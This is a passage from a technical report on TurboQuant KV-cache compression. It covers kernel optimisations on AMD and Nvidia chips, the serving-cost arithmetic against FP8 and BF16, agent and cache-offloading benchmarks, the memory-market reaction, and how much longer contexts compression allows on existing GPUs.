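Some of TurboQuant's slowness could come from immature code, as some of FP8's did. In an earlier version of vLLM, FP8 became faster than BF16 only at about 25,000 tokens. Kübler and colleagues lowered that threshold to 7,000 by improving the kernels.

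### AMD's rewritten kernels

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested how much faster TurboQuant could run with better code. They served MiniMax-M2.5 on two AMD MI355X chips with 64 requests at a time, each with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. vLLM's original TurboQuant kernel reached only 32 percent of BF16's throughput.

They then wrote three replacements, each giving the programmer more control over the chip. The first used Triton, the same language as the original, and reached 65 percent. The second used HIP, AMD's lower-level language, and reached 89 percent. The third used FlyDSL, an AMD tool that generates machine code for a specific chip, and reached 95 percent. FP8 reached 108 percent on the same test.

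Chakrabarti and colleagues also timed the attention kernel by itself, adding one group of changes at a time. The table gives the total speed-up over the original kernel after each addition:

| Change | MiniMax-M2.5, 8K tokens | MiniMax-M2.5, 32K tokens | Qwen-72B, 8K tokens | Qwen-72B, 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process query heads that share keys together; one kernel for prefill and decode | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
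| Store data in reading order; decode two codes per lookup; multiply in BF16 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Call the chip's matrix instructions directly | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Score keys in four parallel groups; share decoded values between query heads | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Keep queries in BF16; blend values on the matrix units | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Use wider matrix instructions; keep the softmax in registers; rearrange values | 7.6 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

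The first change removed duplicate work. Each set of keys and values serves six query heads in MiniMax-M2.5 and eight in Qwen-72B. The original kernel handled each query head separately, so it fetched and decoded the same keys six or eight times for every token. The new kernel decodes them once and compares them with all the queries in the group.

One byte holds two 4-bit codes and has 256 possible values, so the kernel can keep a table of all 256 pairs of decoded numbers. Each lookup then decodes two codes at once, which halves the number of lookups.

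The versions in the last two rows brought the largest gains after that. The Triton kernel converted queries to 32-bit numbers before comparing them with the keys, and the newer versions skip that conversion. They also do more of the work on the matrix units, AMD's equivalent of tensor cores. They keep intermediate results in registers, the small storage right next to the arithmetic units, so the chip doesn't have to write them out and read them back between computing the scores, applying the softmax and combining the values.

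None of these changes affects how TurboQuant compresses the cache, so most of the original slowdown on AMD's chips came from the code, not the algorithm. A kernel that is 7.6 times as fast raised overall throughput only threefold, from 32 to 95 percent, because attention is just part of the work. By a rough calculation, the original kernel took about three quarters of the total running time, and the new one takes less than a third.

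With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, the FlyDSL kernel overtook BF16 and produced 15.8 percent more tokens per second. FP8 produced 37.5 percent more than BF16. TurboQuant's throughput was 88 percent of FP8's at 8,000 tokens and 84 percent at 32,000, so longer prompts didn't help it catch up.

TurboQuant's throughput lead over BF16 at 32,000 tokens probably comes from memory capacity, not faster steps. Each user waited 117 milliseconds between tokens, up to 31 percent longer than with BF16, so the machine could produce more tokens in total only by generating more answers at once. Capacity also accounts for the much larger gains over FP8 in AMD's test of multi-turn agents.

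AMD's results don't carry over to Nvidia chips. vLLM now includes the FlyDSL kernel but, according to its documentation page *flydsl turboquant decode*, selects it only on gfx950, the chip generation that includes the MI355X. On other chips, vLLM falls back to a Triton kernel. The FlyDSL kernel also requires 4-bit keys and values, a head dimension of 128, and groups of 6, 8 or 16 query heads. Llama-3.3-70B, with groups of eight, meets those conditions, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't because its groups have only four.

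### Replacing the codebook

Decoding the codebook still took a lot of computation. A second publication by AMD's engineers, *UltraQuant* (Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues, 2026), keeps the rotation of the keys but replaces the codebook with FP4, a 4-bit format that the MI355X can multiply directly. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each group of 32 numbers shares a scale, which is always a power of two so that the hardware can apply it with little computation.

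These values fit rotated keys less well than TurboQuant's codebook, but the chip no longer has to look anything up. The table compares the two with FP8 on MiniMax-M2.5, for eight requests of about 32,000 tokens:

| Cache | Data read per step | Time for attention |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 1 | 1 |
| TurboQuant codebook, optimized kernel | about 0.5 | 2.45 |
| UltraQuant | about 0.5 | 1.18 |

Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that a 4-bit KV cache increases capacity but doesn't make the kernel faster. TurboQuant's attention step took almost two and a half times as long as FP8's, although it read only half as much data. UltraQuant was 18 percent slower than FP8. In the serving test with 64 requests and 32,000-token prompts, where memory capacity also matters, UltraQuant reached 1.38 times BF16's throughput and FP8 reached 1.37.

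Two papers from November 2026 show that this doesn't hold for every 4-bit format. *FOSCAR* (Zhuang, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2026) stores keys and values at 4 bits with evenly spaced levels. On an H100, its attention kernel averaged 2.83 times the speed of a leading BF16 kernel and 1.71 times the speed of one for FP8. Its cache, including scales and offsets, is 1.78 times smaller than an FP8 cache, so the kernel achieved nearly all the speedup over FP8 that the smaller size allows.

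Even spacing makes this easier because the kernel never has to reconstruct the individual numbers. If a key's numbers are kᵢ = s · cᵢ + z, where cᵢ is the stored code, s the scale and z the offset, then its score is

q · k = s · Σ qᵢcᵢ + z · Σ qᵢ

If a format's levels are evenly spaced, the tensor cores can multiply the query by the raw codes after a quick rearrangement of bits. The kernel then applies the scale once per key instead of 128 times, and it computes the sum of the query's numbers only once. With TurboQuant, the kernel can also apply each key's stored length at the end, but the codebook entries are unevenly spaced, so it still has to look up 128 of them per key. Zhuang and colleagues note that formats with uneven spacing need separate kernels. In vLLM's version of TurboQuant, multiplying by the raw codes would work for the values, which have evenly spaced levels, but not for the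 keys.

The codebook explains only part of the advantage over older kernels. When Zhuang and colleagues switched the shortcut off in a 2-bit version of their H100 kernel, they found that it made a difference of only 7 to 15 percent. The rest of the advantage came from how the kernel organizes its work, mainly from fetching the next keys while the chip is still processing the current ones. A TurboQuant kernel for Nvidia chips could do the same.

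Newer chips make decoding in software harder. From the H100 to the next-generation B200, memory bandwidth grew 2.39-fold but the instruction rate grew only 11 percent, leaving fewer than five instructions per byte. On the B200, the same shortcut made the 2-bit kernel more than seven times as fast. The B200 can also multiply FP4 numbers directly, which gives operators another reason to prefer FP4 to a codebook.

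Zhang built a fast kernel for NVFP4, Nvidia's version of FP4, on the H200, which has no FP4 hardware. These are the times for a complete decode step of Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM:

| Requests × tokens each | FP8 | NVFP4, vLLM's own kernel | NVFP4, Zhang's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16K | 4.97 ms | 5.52 ms | 4.92 ms |
| 8 × 32K | 10.25 ms | 15.69 ms | 8.06 ms |
| 32 × 16K | 12.66 ms | 26.36 ms | 10.94 ms |
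| 16 × 64K | 26.90 ms | 47.59 ms | 16.35 ms |

The two NVFP4 columns use the same 4-bit format, but one is slower than FP8 in every row and the other is faster. With eight or more requests, a step with Zhang's kernel ran 1.12 to 1.64 times as fast as one with FP8. It ran only 1.04 to 1.24 times as fast as one with a newer FP8 kernel that developers have proposed for vLLM.

In Zhang's measurements, the time needed to read the weights also limits the gain from a faster kernel. For eight requests of 16,000 tokens, the attention kernel's time fell from 2.88 to 1.50 milliseconds, but the whole step became only 1.12 times as fast. Reading the model's 16 GB of weights takes at least 3.3 milliseconds regardless of the cache format. On Qwen2.5-72B, with its weights in 8 bits, the speedup over FP8 was at most 1.18 times. Prefill was 7 percent slower than with FP8, so a service with long prompts and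 short answers could be slower overall.

Developers have proposed a new TurboQuant kernel for Nvidia's H100 and H200, but vLLM had not adopted it as of November 2026. According to Zhang, the developers compared the new kernel with BF16 and vLLM's existing TurboQuant kernel, but not with an FP8 cache.

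## How much could it lower the cost of serving?

A smaller cache lowers the cost of serving only if it lets the machine produce more tokens per hour or lets the operator run fewer machines. In the best case, shrinking the cache 6.4 times would cut the cost of generating text with Llama-3.3-70B by 84 percent, but counting the work of reading prompts reduces the saving to about half. For the 4-bit version at realistic speeds, the saving drops to between 14 and 23 percent, which is less than FP8 saves. TurboQuant's clearest advantage over FP8 is in long conversations that keep returning to the same server.

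### The price of a token

The cost model has one line:

cost per token = machine cost per hour / tokens per hour

A rented machine costs the same whether its memory is full or half empty, so freeing memory saves nothing by itself.

In mid-October 2026, specialist GPU rental companies charged $2.74 per hour for an H100 in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon's on-demand rate was $6.88, according to IntuitionLabs. At $2.74 each, four H100s cost $10.96 per hour. An operator who pays Amazon's rate can multiply every dollar figure below by 2.5, and the percentages stay the same.

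### The best case

Four H100s have 320 GB of memory. If the serving software reserves a tenth of that and the weights of Llama-3.3-70B take 141 GB, about 147 GB remains for caches. A request of 8,192 tokens, prompt and answer together, needs 2.68 GB of cache in BF16, so 54 requests fit. Google's 2.5-bit version makes the cache 6.4 times smaller, so 350 fit.

When the cache memory is full, each decode step reads about 288 GB of weights and caches, whatever the cache format. At the chips' full bandwidth, that takes about 21.5 milliseconds. Each step produces one token per request, so throughput grows in proportion to the number of requests, from about 2,530 to 16,300 tokens per second. The cost per million tokens falls from $1.20 to $0.19, and each user still gets about 47 tokens per second.

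This requires 350 requests running at the same time, all day. If only 40 arrive, they all fit in an uncompressed cache and compression saves nothing. An operator with a steady 350 requests could instead cut the number of servers, since it would need seven without compression. Making each server smaller is harder, because two H100s would have only 3 GB left after loading the weights, enough for just seven requests even at 6.4 times compression.

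Demand for GPUs was strong in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40 percent rise in H100 rental prices, and the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. But even during a market-wide shortage, an individual server may still have spare capacity at night.

The chips must also have enough spare computing capacity. Decoding for 350 users would use about two thirds of their peak arithmetic rate, by a rough count of the multiplications. That leaves little capacity for prefill, which compression does not shorten.

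### Counting the prompts

Suppose each request has a prompt of 7,168 tokens and an answer of 1,024. Reading one such prompt takes about 10¹⁵ operations, or 0.27 seconds on four H100s running at their peak rate. Here is what happens to one full load of requests:

| | BF16 cache | Cache 6.4 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 54 | 350 |
| Time to read the prompts | 15 s | 95 s |
| Time to write the answers | 22 s | 22 s |
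| Total | 37 s | 117 s |
| Answer tokens per second | 1,510 | 3,050 |

The compressed server answers 6.5 times as many requests but takes 3.2 times as long to finish them, so its throughput only doubles. The cost per million answer tokens, including the cost of processing the prompts, falls from $2.01 to $1.00.

Serving software can read one user's prompt while it decodes for others. That mostly helps the uncompressed server, which has idle arithmetic units during decode, so the gain from compression would be even smaller. Compression helps more when answers are longer, or when prompts share text with earlier ones and so take less computation to read.

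### Adding the measured overheads

vLLM has no 2.5-bit setting. Its 4-bit setting holds up to 3.4 times as many tokens as BF16, or 186 requests in this example. Kurtić and colleagues measured its throughput on this model and these chips at 75 percent of BF16's when both served the same requests.

That 75 percent is probably too kind for this workload, because the prompts behind it were shorter. On longer texts, attention with AMD's optimised kernel took 2.45 times as long as with FP8. The table applies each of these penalties to the example, one at a time:

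| Cache | Requests that fit | Cost per million tokens, decode only | Cost with 7,168-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 54 | $1.20 | $2.01 |
| FP8 | 109 | $0.60 | $1.41 |
| 4-bit TurboQuant, free dequantization | 186 | $0.35 | $1.16 |
| 4-bit TurboQuant, 75% of that throughput | 186 | $0.47 | $1.55 |
| 4-bit TurboQuant, attention 2.45 times as slow as FP8's | 186 | $0.92 | $1.73 |
| 2.5-bit TurboQuant, free dequantization | 350 | $0.19 | $1.00 |

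These prices are minimums because they assume full bandwidth and peak arithmetic everywhere else. The comparison between rows is more reliable than the dollar amounts, but the 2.45 figure comes from an AMD chip, and an H100 could do better or worse.

With prompts included, FP8 is cheaper than 4-bit TurboQuant under either penalty. Even with more memory, the server in the last 4-bit row could never exceed roughly 4,100 tokens per second, because each request adds about a quarter of a millisecond to every decode step. FP8 already reaches about 5,080 tokens per second with 109 requests.

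Load tests by Kurtić and colleagues support the general pattern. In the burst of 300 requests, FP8, which halves the size of the cache, delivered 2.6 times the throughput of BF16. At the same rent, that lowers the cost per token by 62 percent.

TurboQuant cut throughput by 40 to 52 percent when Qwen3-30B ran on two H100s with memory to spare, probably under the same kind of burst. At that throughput, each token costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much. Kurtić and colleagues advise operators to stay with BF16 when memory isn't the bottleneck.

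So to beat FP8 on cost, TurboQuant has to save work other than decoding. Prefill is the obvious candidate because it makes up much of the cost.

### Agents and repeated prompts

An agent is a model that works through a task in many turns, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Each turn sends the model the whole history again plus a little new text. With prefix caching, the server can reuse the history's cache and process only the new text. But while the agent waits for a tool, its cache takes up memory that other requests could use.

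Chakrabarti and colleagues tested this situation with MiniMax-M2.5 on two MI355X chips. They ran 100 conversations of six rounds each, 32 at a time. All conversations shared an opening of 2,000 tokens, and each had about 25,000 tokens of its own. Every round then added 2,000 to 3,000 tokens of input and a 200-token answer.

| | FP8 | 4-bit TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompt tokens found in the cache | 5.3% | 67.7% |
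| Median time to first token | 13.9 s | 0.89 s |
| Total throughput, tokens per second | 17,536 | 28,539 |

The wait for the first token fell by a factor of almost 16 (the engineers' summary gives 17.1, which doesn't match their figures). Throughput rose by a factor of 1.63, which lowers the cost per token by 39 percent. The token totals behind the throughput figure must include prompt tokens, because the answers make up less than 1 percent of the text.

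The gain comes from having to reread less of each conversation. Suppose a conversation in its fourth round is about 37,000 tokens long, of which about 2,500 are new. If the server still has the cache from the third round, it reads only the new tokens. If it had to evict that cache to make room, it must read about 35,000 tokens, everything except the shared opening, before it can start to answer. That long prefill also occupies the chips and delays other users.

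With FP8, the hit rate was only 5.3 percent. The shared opening accounts for about 5.5 percent of an average prompt, so almost none of the individual conversation histories survived in the cache. The hit rate for this workload can't exceed about 82 percent, because every conversation has to be read once, and TurboQuant got most of the way to that limit.

The hit rate rose so much, even though a TurboQuant cache for this model holds only about 1.6 times as many tokens as an FP8 cache, because servers usually evict whichever cache has gone unused the longest. Suppose ten conversations take turns and memory holds nine. The server always evicts the conversation due next, so it never finds the cache for the next turn. If memory held all ten, it would always find it. Real traffic is less regular, but the hit rate still rises steeply once the conversations in progress nearly fit.

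This also limits what the test can show. FP8 would have held all the conversations if there had been fewer, and its faster attention would have made it the faster format, while neither format could have held many more. Chakrabarti and colleagues present the test as a scenario in which TurboQuant is especially effective, and they chose its size accordingly.

Under TurboQuant, the server had to process about a third as many prompt tokens as under FP8 (32 percent of the total, against 95 percent). If this prefill had been the only work, throughput would have nearly tripled. It rose by a factor of 1.63, and slower attention is one likely reason for the smaller gain.

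### Moving caches to ordinary memory

A server can move a cache to ordinary memory instead of discarding it, then copy it back when the conversation resumes. In August 2026, AMD combined this method with TurboQuant in LMCache, an open-source program that manages such copies.

AMD's engineers had to adapt the software to a cache with two layouts, one for the exempt BF16 layers and one for the packed 4-bit codes. The software copies the packed bytes without unpacking them, so they return unchanged. In a check with 32 simultaneous requests, all 480 answers were correct after the software repeatedly moved cache data to ordinary memory and back.

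For the speed test, AMD replayed 739 recorded coding sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For 20 minutes, 32 users at a time sent requests with about 100,000 tokens of context. The engineers limited the cache to a small share of GPU memory so that it would overflow, and gave both formats 128 GB of ordinary memory.

| | BF16 | 4-bit TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed | 189 | 385 |
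| Time to first token that 95% of requests stayed under | 140 s | 53 s |
| Tokens held in GPU memory | 201,280 | 648,064 |
| Share of prompt tokens found in either memory | 75.2% | 86.8% |
| Data copied between the memories | 3.30 TB | 1.94 TB |

The share the server has to recompute fell from 25 percent to 13, which matters more than the seemingly small difference in hit rates. Serving twice as many requests on the same machine halves the cost per request. Copying took only 4 to 6 percent of the run and overlapped with other work.

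An operator could also buy more ordinary memory. With 256 GB, BF16 completed as many requests as TurboQuant did with 68 GB, although users still waited longer.

FP8 is harder to beat here too. When AMD reduced the ordinary memory to between 17 and 34 GB, TurboQuant completed more requests because the FP8 caches no longer fit. At 68 GB they fit, and FP8 completed more. The headline comparison, at 128 GB, leaves out FP8, which would probably have won. TurboQuant's advantage is therefore limited to the range of memory sizes where its caches fit and FP8's don't. Servers with very many users or very long histories may well be in that range, but an operator has to measure to find out.

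### Other methods also gain less speed than capacity

TurboQuant is not unusual in this. Other compressed caches hold several times as many requests and produce, at best, somewhat more tokens.

*TriAxialKV* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for agents that stores some tokens in 2 bits and others in 4, depending on how recent a token is, whether it comes from text or an image, and what role it plays. Tool descriptions get 4 bits, for example, because the model has to copy function names exactly. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which the model operates a computer by looking at screenshots, the method served 3.4 to 4.0 times as many requests at once as BF16. Throughput was 1.26 to 1.52 times as high, which lowers the cost per token by 21 to 34 percent.

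They also compared several methods on one Nvidia B200 with a model of 32 billion weights:

| Method | Cache capacity | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 1 |
| FP4, as built into the serving program SGLang | 3.16 | 0.55 |
| TriAxialKV, 4 bits throughout | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| TriAxialKV, mixed 2 and 4 bits | 4.51 | 1.32 |
| OSCAR, a 2-bit method | 5.70 | 0.98 |

The two 4-bit caches have the same capacity, yet one more than doubles the other's throughput. OSCAR has the largest capacity but no gain in throughput. Shen and colleagues attribute this to extra work during prefill, when OSCAR rotates the new vectors and converts the cached ones back to BF16. The prompts in this test averaged 11,000 tokens and the answers 300, so slowing prefill reduces throughput substantially.

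The result is similar for the opposite workload, with prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 32,768, where prefill is a small part of the work. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* presents TaSQ, which stores keys and values at about 1.25 bits per number. On a single RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, TaSQ increased the number of tokens that fit in the cache of a 4-billion-weight model from 235,257 to 2,935,184, or 12.5 times as many. The largest batch grew from 6 requests to 84.

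Peak throughput rose by a factor of 1.87, from 220.8 to 412.6 tokens per second. If decoding the compressed cache had taken no time, serving 14 times as many requests should have produced close to 14 times as many tokens per second, by the same reasoning as in the best case for the 70B model. The time spent looking up and rebuilding the keys and values eliminated most of that potential gain. Compression also lengthened the time to first token by 10 to 14 percent.

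A cost reduction of 47 percent is still worth having. It came against BF16, though, and neither study measured an FP8 cache.

### Who uses it

Anyone can switch TurboQuant on in vLLM, and AMD offers a ready-made package with its own kernels and the LMCache extension, but this doesn't show that people are using it. AMD's results come from its own engineers' benchmarks and don't include a customer's bill before and after adopting TurboQuant.

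One known commercial use of TurboQuant is in vector search. Mellor (2026), in *Qdrant and TurboQuant compression*, reports that Qdrant, which sells a vector search database, has a compression scheme based on TurboQuant. Such a database stores vectors that represent documents or images and finds the ones nearest to a query. This use has no bearing on the cost of running a language model.

It is unclear whether Google's own Gemini models use TurboQuant. The most suggestive document is SEMICON Taiwan's abstract for *Squeezing the Silicon*, a talk that Nikhil Cherian, a senior director of supply chain infrastructure at Google Cloud, gave in September 2026. The organisers write that Google "is deploying" a combined hardware and software plan against the memory shortage, and they list TurboQuant among its key technologies. They mention Gemini separately, as an example of a model whose weights need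 a great deal of memory. The abstract is consistent with Google running TurboQuant in production, testing it in trials, or only using it as an example in a talk.

The abstract also repeats the mismatched figures from March (3 bits and a sixfold saving with no loss of accuracy), so these are probably not new measurements from Google's servers.

### Memory-chip shares and the demand for memory

Investors reacted to the March announcement as though the saving were real and would affect the whole memory market. On 26 March 2026, The Edge Singapore reported that shares in South Korea's SK Hynix had fallen by as much as 6.4 percent and those in Japan's Kioxia by 6.4 percent, after Micron and Sandisk fell in New York the day before. The two American stocks then fell further, by 6.97 percent for Micron and 11.02 percent for Sandisk (Financial News, 2026).

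TurboQuant can't explain all of that. In the same session, Intel lost 6.53 percent and the chipmaker TSMC lost 6.22 percent, though neither depends on memory sales. Sandisk and Kioxia make flash storage, which stores files and rarely holds a live KV cache. Network World's *Google Research touts memory-compression breakthrough for AI processing* notes that the entire market was weak at the time. It also cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that DDR5 memory sticks, the kind used in ordinary computers, had fallen 15 to 30 percent in price within a few weeks. Part of that decline may have come before the announcement.

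Most analysts thought the sell-off was overdone. Ben Barringer of the investment firm Quilter Cheviot attributed it to shareholders taking profits after a long rise, according to Quartz. Ray Wang of SemiAnalysis argued that removing a bottleneck leads to more powerful models, which need better hardware. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, made a less reassuring comparison that caught on, calling TurboQuant "Google's DeepSeek" after the Chinese laboratory whose cheap model had alarmed investors in 2025.

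In Citi's *Episode 73 Transcript*, the analyst Peter Lee goes further and expects TurboQuant to increase demand for memory. He cites the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. If AI becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending on chips rises.

Whether memory purchases rise depends on how strongly usage responds to price. An H100's fast memory is built into the same package as the chip, so operators buy the two together. With the 1.63-fold throughput from AMD's agent test, the same traffic needs 39 percent fewer chips. The lower cost would have to increase usage by more than 63 percent before memory purchases rose above their old level. That is possible for agents, whose users often hit spending limits, but Lee doesn't estimate how much usage would grow.

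A simpler reason to expect little effect on memory makers is that TurboQuant doesn't reduce the memory that training and model weights need. Taiwan's Economic Daily News made this point in March, according to TrendForce's *Google Says Memory Tops 75% of Server BOM* (2026).

Memory has become far more expensive since then. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects contract prices to rise around 270 percent for server memory and about 235 percent for server flash drives over 2026. It projects that memory and flash will take 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Cherian put memory at more than 75 percent of the hardware cost of an AI server.

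None of this confirms the Jevons argument. Rising demand for AI would have pushed prices up with or without TurboQuant, and a method that few companies are known to use can't have moved them much. Still, the fears raised in March have not come true.

Compression saves more money when memory is expensive. In AMD's coding-agent test, TurboQuant with 68 GB of ordinary memory matched BF16 with 256 GB. If TrendForce's forecast holds, the 188 GB saved will cost as much at the end of 2026 as about 700 GB did at the start.

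## Could existing hardware handle longer contexts?

Existing hardware could handle longer contexts where memory is the limit, which is mostly the case on small cards. A 24 GB card has room for about 42,000 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B's cache. If the cache were 3.4 times smaller, about 143,000 would fit, which is more than the model's context window. An 80 GB H100 can already hold three full context windows without compression. Extra room for tokens doesn't make a long prompt faster to process, and it doesn't improve a model that handles long texts poorly.

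### How many tokens fit

The calculation takes one line:

tokens that fit = (usable memory − weights) / cache bytes per token

The cache size is the most reliable part of the estimate. In *Transformer-FSQ* (2026), the memory a GPU allocated for a small Qwen model's cache matched the size formula to the byte, at 900,874,240 bytes for 7,855 tokens. Usable memory is harder to predict because the software needs some space for intermediate results. The examples here set aside a tenth of the card's memory for that.

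On a 24 GB card, this leaves 21.6 GB. Llama-3.1-8B's weights take 16.06 GB in BF16, and the remaining 5.54 GB holds about 42,000 tokens at 131,072 bytes each. The upper bound of 61,000 for the L4 is higher because it leaves no memory for the software. An H100 has 72 GB of usable memory, and the 56 GB left after the weights holds about 427,000 tokens.

| Cache for Llama-3.1-8B | Compression ratio | Tokens on a 24 GB card | Tokens on an 80 GB H100 |
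|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 42,000 | 427,000 |
| FP8 | 2 | 84,000 | 854,000 |
| 4-bit TurboQuant in vLLM, this model | 2.8 | 119,000 | 1.2 million |
| 4-bit TurboQuant in vLLM, best case | 3.4 | 143,000 | 1.5 million |
| 2.5-bit TurboQuant | 6.4 | 269,000 | 2.7 million |

Llama-3.1-8B accepts at most 131,072 tokens. To fit that many on the 24 GB card, the cache has to shrink by a factor of 3.1. Kurtić and colleagues report that vLLM's 4-bit setting can shrink it by a factor of up to 3.4, which would be enough. But four of the model's layers are exempt from this setting, so its cache shrinks by a factor of only 2.8, and the card holds about 12,000 tokens fewer than the full window. An operator could make up the difference by letting vLLM fill 93 percent of the card's memory instead of 90, if the intermediate results still fit.

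The H100 already has room for 3.3 full context windows without compression, so no setting in the table lengthens the context. Compression lets the card serve more users instead, and at a ratio of 2.8 it can hold nine requests with full windows rather than three.

Shrinking the weights can help as much as shrinking the cache. At about 4 bits per weight, Llama-3.1-8B takes 4.7 GB, which leaves room on the 24 GB card for 129,000 tokens of uncompressed cache. Compressing the weights lowers accuracy, but most people who run models on their own computers do it anyway.

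### Claims that leave out the weights

Some widely repeated examples skip the step in the formula that subtracts the model's weights. InfoQ's *Google’s TurboQuant Compression May Support Faster Inference* reports a calculation by Darshan Fofadiya, an AI researcher at Amazon, for a 70B Llama model with a million tokens of context. The cache takes 328 GB in BF16 and 72 GB at 3.5 bits, which fits on a single H100, as the article says. But the article also mentions that the weights need another 140 GB, which brings the total to 212 GB and requires at least three H100s. Llama-3.3-70B also can't accept a million tokens, however much memory is available.

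*Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) makes a similar claim for a different method, which reduces the cache of a 70B model from 43 GB to 8.5 GB at 128,000 tokens. This is supposed to make long contexts possible on a single 24 GB consumer card, but the model's weights alone would take 35 GB even at 4 bits each.

### Does sixfold compression give sixfold context?

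In theory, existing hardware could hold six times as many tokens in the cache. The weights and reserved memory leave the same amount of space for the cache, but each token takes up a sixth of the bytes. In practice, the gain can be smaller.

*VQKV* (2026), which presents another compression method, reports a direct test. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on a 48 GB card with a prompt of 65,536 tokens and let it generate text until memory ran out. With an uncompressed cache, the model failed at about 190,000 tokens. With a cache 82.8 percent smaller, a 5.8-fold reduction, it exceeded 824,000 tokens. The length therefore grew 4.3-fold, about three quarters as much as the cache shrank.

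Some of the working memory probably grows with the text, which would limit the gain because cache compression doesn't shrink it. At 190,000 tokens, the weights and the uncompressed cache take about 41 GB, leaving 7 GB for everything else. At 824,000 tokens, the weights and the compressed cache take only about 35 GB, but the remaining 13 GB was evidently not enough to go much further. The size of this effect depends on the software. Kurtić and colleagues found that capacity in vLLM rose by almost exactly the compression ratio.

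The *VQKV* test measures only memory. Both lengths exceed the model's 131,072-token window, so there is no reason to expect sensible text near the end.

The larger obstacle to sixfold context with TurboQuant is achieving sixfold compression. vLLM's settings don't provide it, and the 2.5-bit caches that come close lose accuracy on long texts.

### Tests on consumer cards

Hobbyists took up TurboQuant quickly because their graphics cards have little memory and they usually serve one user. Three sets of tests from April and May 2026 report their hardware and settings. All three used versions of llama.cpp, compressed the weights to about 3 or 4 bits, and used a TurboQuant format called turbo3, which stores roughly 3 bits per number.

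| Card | Model | Context without TurboQuant | Context with TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4070 laptop, 8 GB | Llama-3.1-8B | 8,192 (16-bit cache) | 64,000 |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | Mistral-Small-3.2, 24B | 8,192 (16-bit cache) | 100,000 |
| RTX 3090 Ti, 24 GB | Qwen3.6-27B | 64,000 (8-bit cache) | 192,000 |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | Gemma-4-31B | 131,072 (8-bit cache) | 262,144 |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | Qwen3.5-27B | 262,144 (8-bit cache) | 262,144 |

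The first two rows come from AI Engineering Lab's *llama-cpp-turboquant-guide* (2026), which advertises 12.2 times more context on the RTX 3090. That figure is 100,000 tokens divided by 8,192, but neither number is the card's limit. A table in the same guide shows that a 32,000-token uncompressed cache leaves 5.6 GB free, while a 100,000-token TurboQuant cache leaves 6.8 GB free. If both caches filled the card, the gain would be close to TurboQuant's cache compression ratio, which the guide gives as 4.3.

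The laptop result is more convincing. At 64,000 tokens, an uncompressed cache would take 8.4 GB, which is more than the card's total memory. The model's weights leave room for an uncompressed cache of at most 25,000 tokens, so TurboQuant made the context at least two and a half times as long.

The guide also reports speed losses of 5 to 8 percent, but its published test prompt is a short request to explain attention in at least 400 words. The server reserved memory for 64,000 or 100,000 tokens and used very little of it, so these figures don't show how fast the model runs with a long text in the cache.

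*Qwen3.6 GGUF Smoke Tests* (2026) has the same problem with its baseline. It kept the keys at 8 bits and compressed only the values, which saves less than a third of the memory of an 8-bit cache. A saving that small can't triple the context, so the 8-bit cache could have held well over 64,000 tokens. The TurboQuant run was also about half as fast, at 25 tokens per second against 49, although a different TurboQuant build reached about 56 on the same family of models.

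*Turbo3 vs q8_0* (Prateek, 2026) makes the most careful comparison, running Gemma-4-31B on an RTX 5090. The 8-bit cache fit at 131,072 tokens but failed to load at 262,144, while turbo3 ran at the longer setting. Prateek describes 131,072 as the largest round number that worked. Judging by the article's memory figures, the 8-bit cache could probably have handled more than that, though less than 200,000 tokens, so the real gain is less than double.

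With Qwen3.5-27B on the same card, the 8-bit cache fit at 262,144 tokens without TurboQuant. Like many newer models, Qwen3.5-27B needs less cache per token, so TurboQuant did not allow a longer context.

Older methods had already allowed longer contexts on a single GPU. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) lists KVQuant, which supported a million tokens on an 80 GB A100, and TailorKV, which ran 128,000 tokens on an RTX 3090 at 82 milliseconds per token.

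### The context window comes from training

A server's configuration can set the context window lower than the model allows, as *You don't need long context* (2026) points out. An operator short of memory may set a 32,000-token window for a model built for 128,000. Compression can free enough memory to restore the full window, but it can't extend the window past the model's own limit.

That limit depends on how the model represents each token's position and on how far apart related tokens were in its training texts. If no training text was long enough to place two tokens 200,000 positions apart, the model had no chance to learn how to handle that distance. Developers have lengthened context windows by changing the position encoding and by training on texts whose distant parts refer to one another, according to the review in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026).

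Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 is slightly smaller than Llama-3.1-8B and needs the same 128 KiB of cache per token, but Agrawal and Mayer give its window as 32,000 tokens, a quarter of Llama's. The cache for a full window takes 4.3 GB, which already fits on a 24 GB card beside the BF16 weights. TurboQuant would therefore shrink the cache without increasing the model's maximum context.

Window size limits context length less often than it used to. *You don't need long context* puts the typical window of a frontier model at about 256,000 tokens or more, and Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, list models with windows of up to a million tokens, including GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3. For these models, memory is more likely than window size to be the limit.

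### How long a long prompt takes to read

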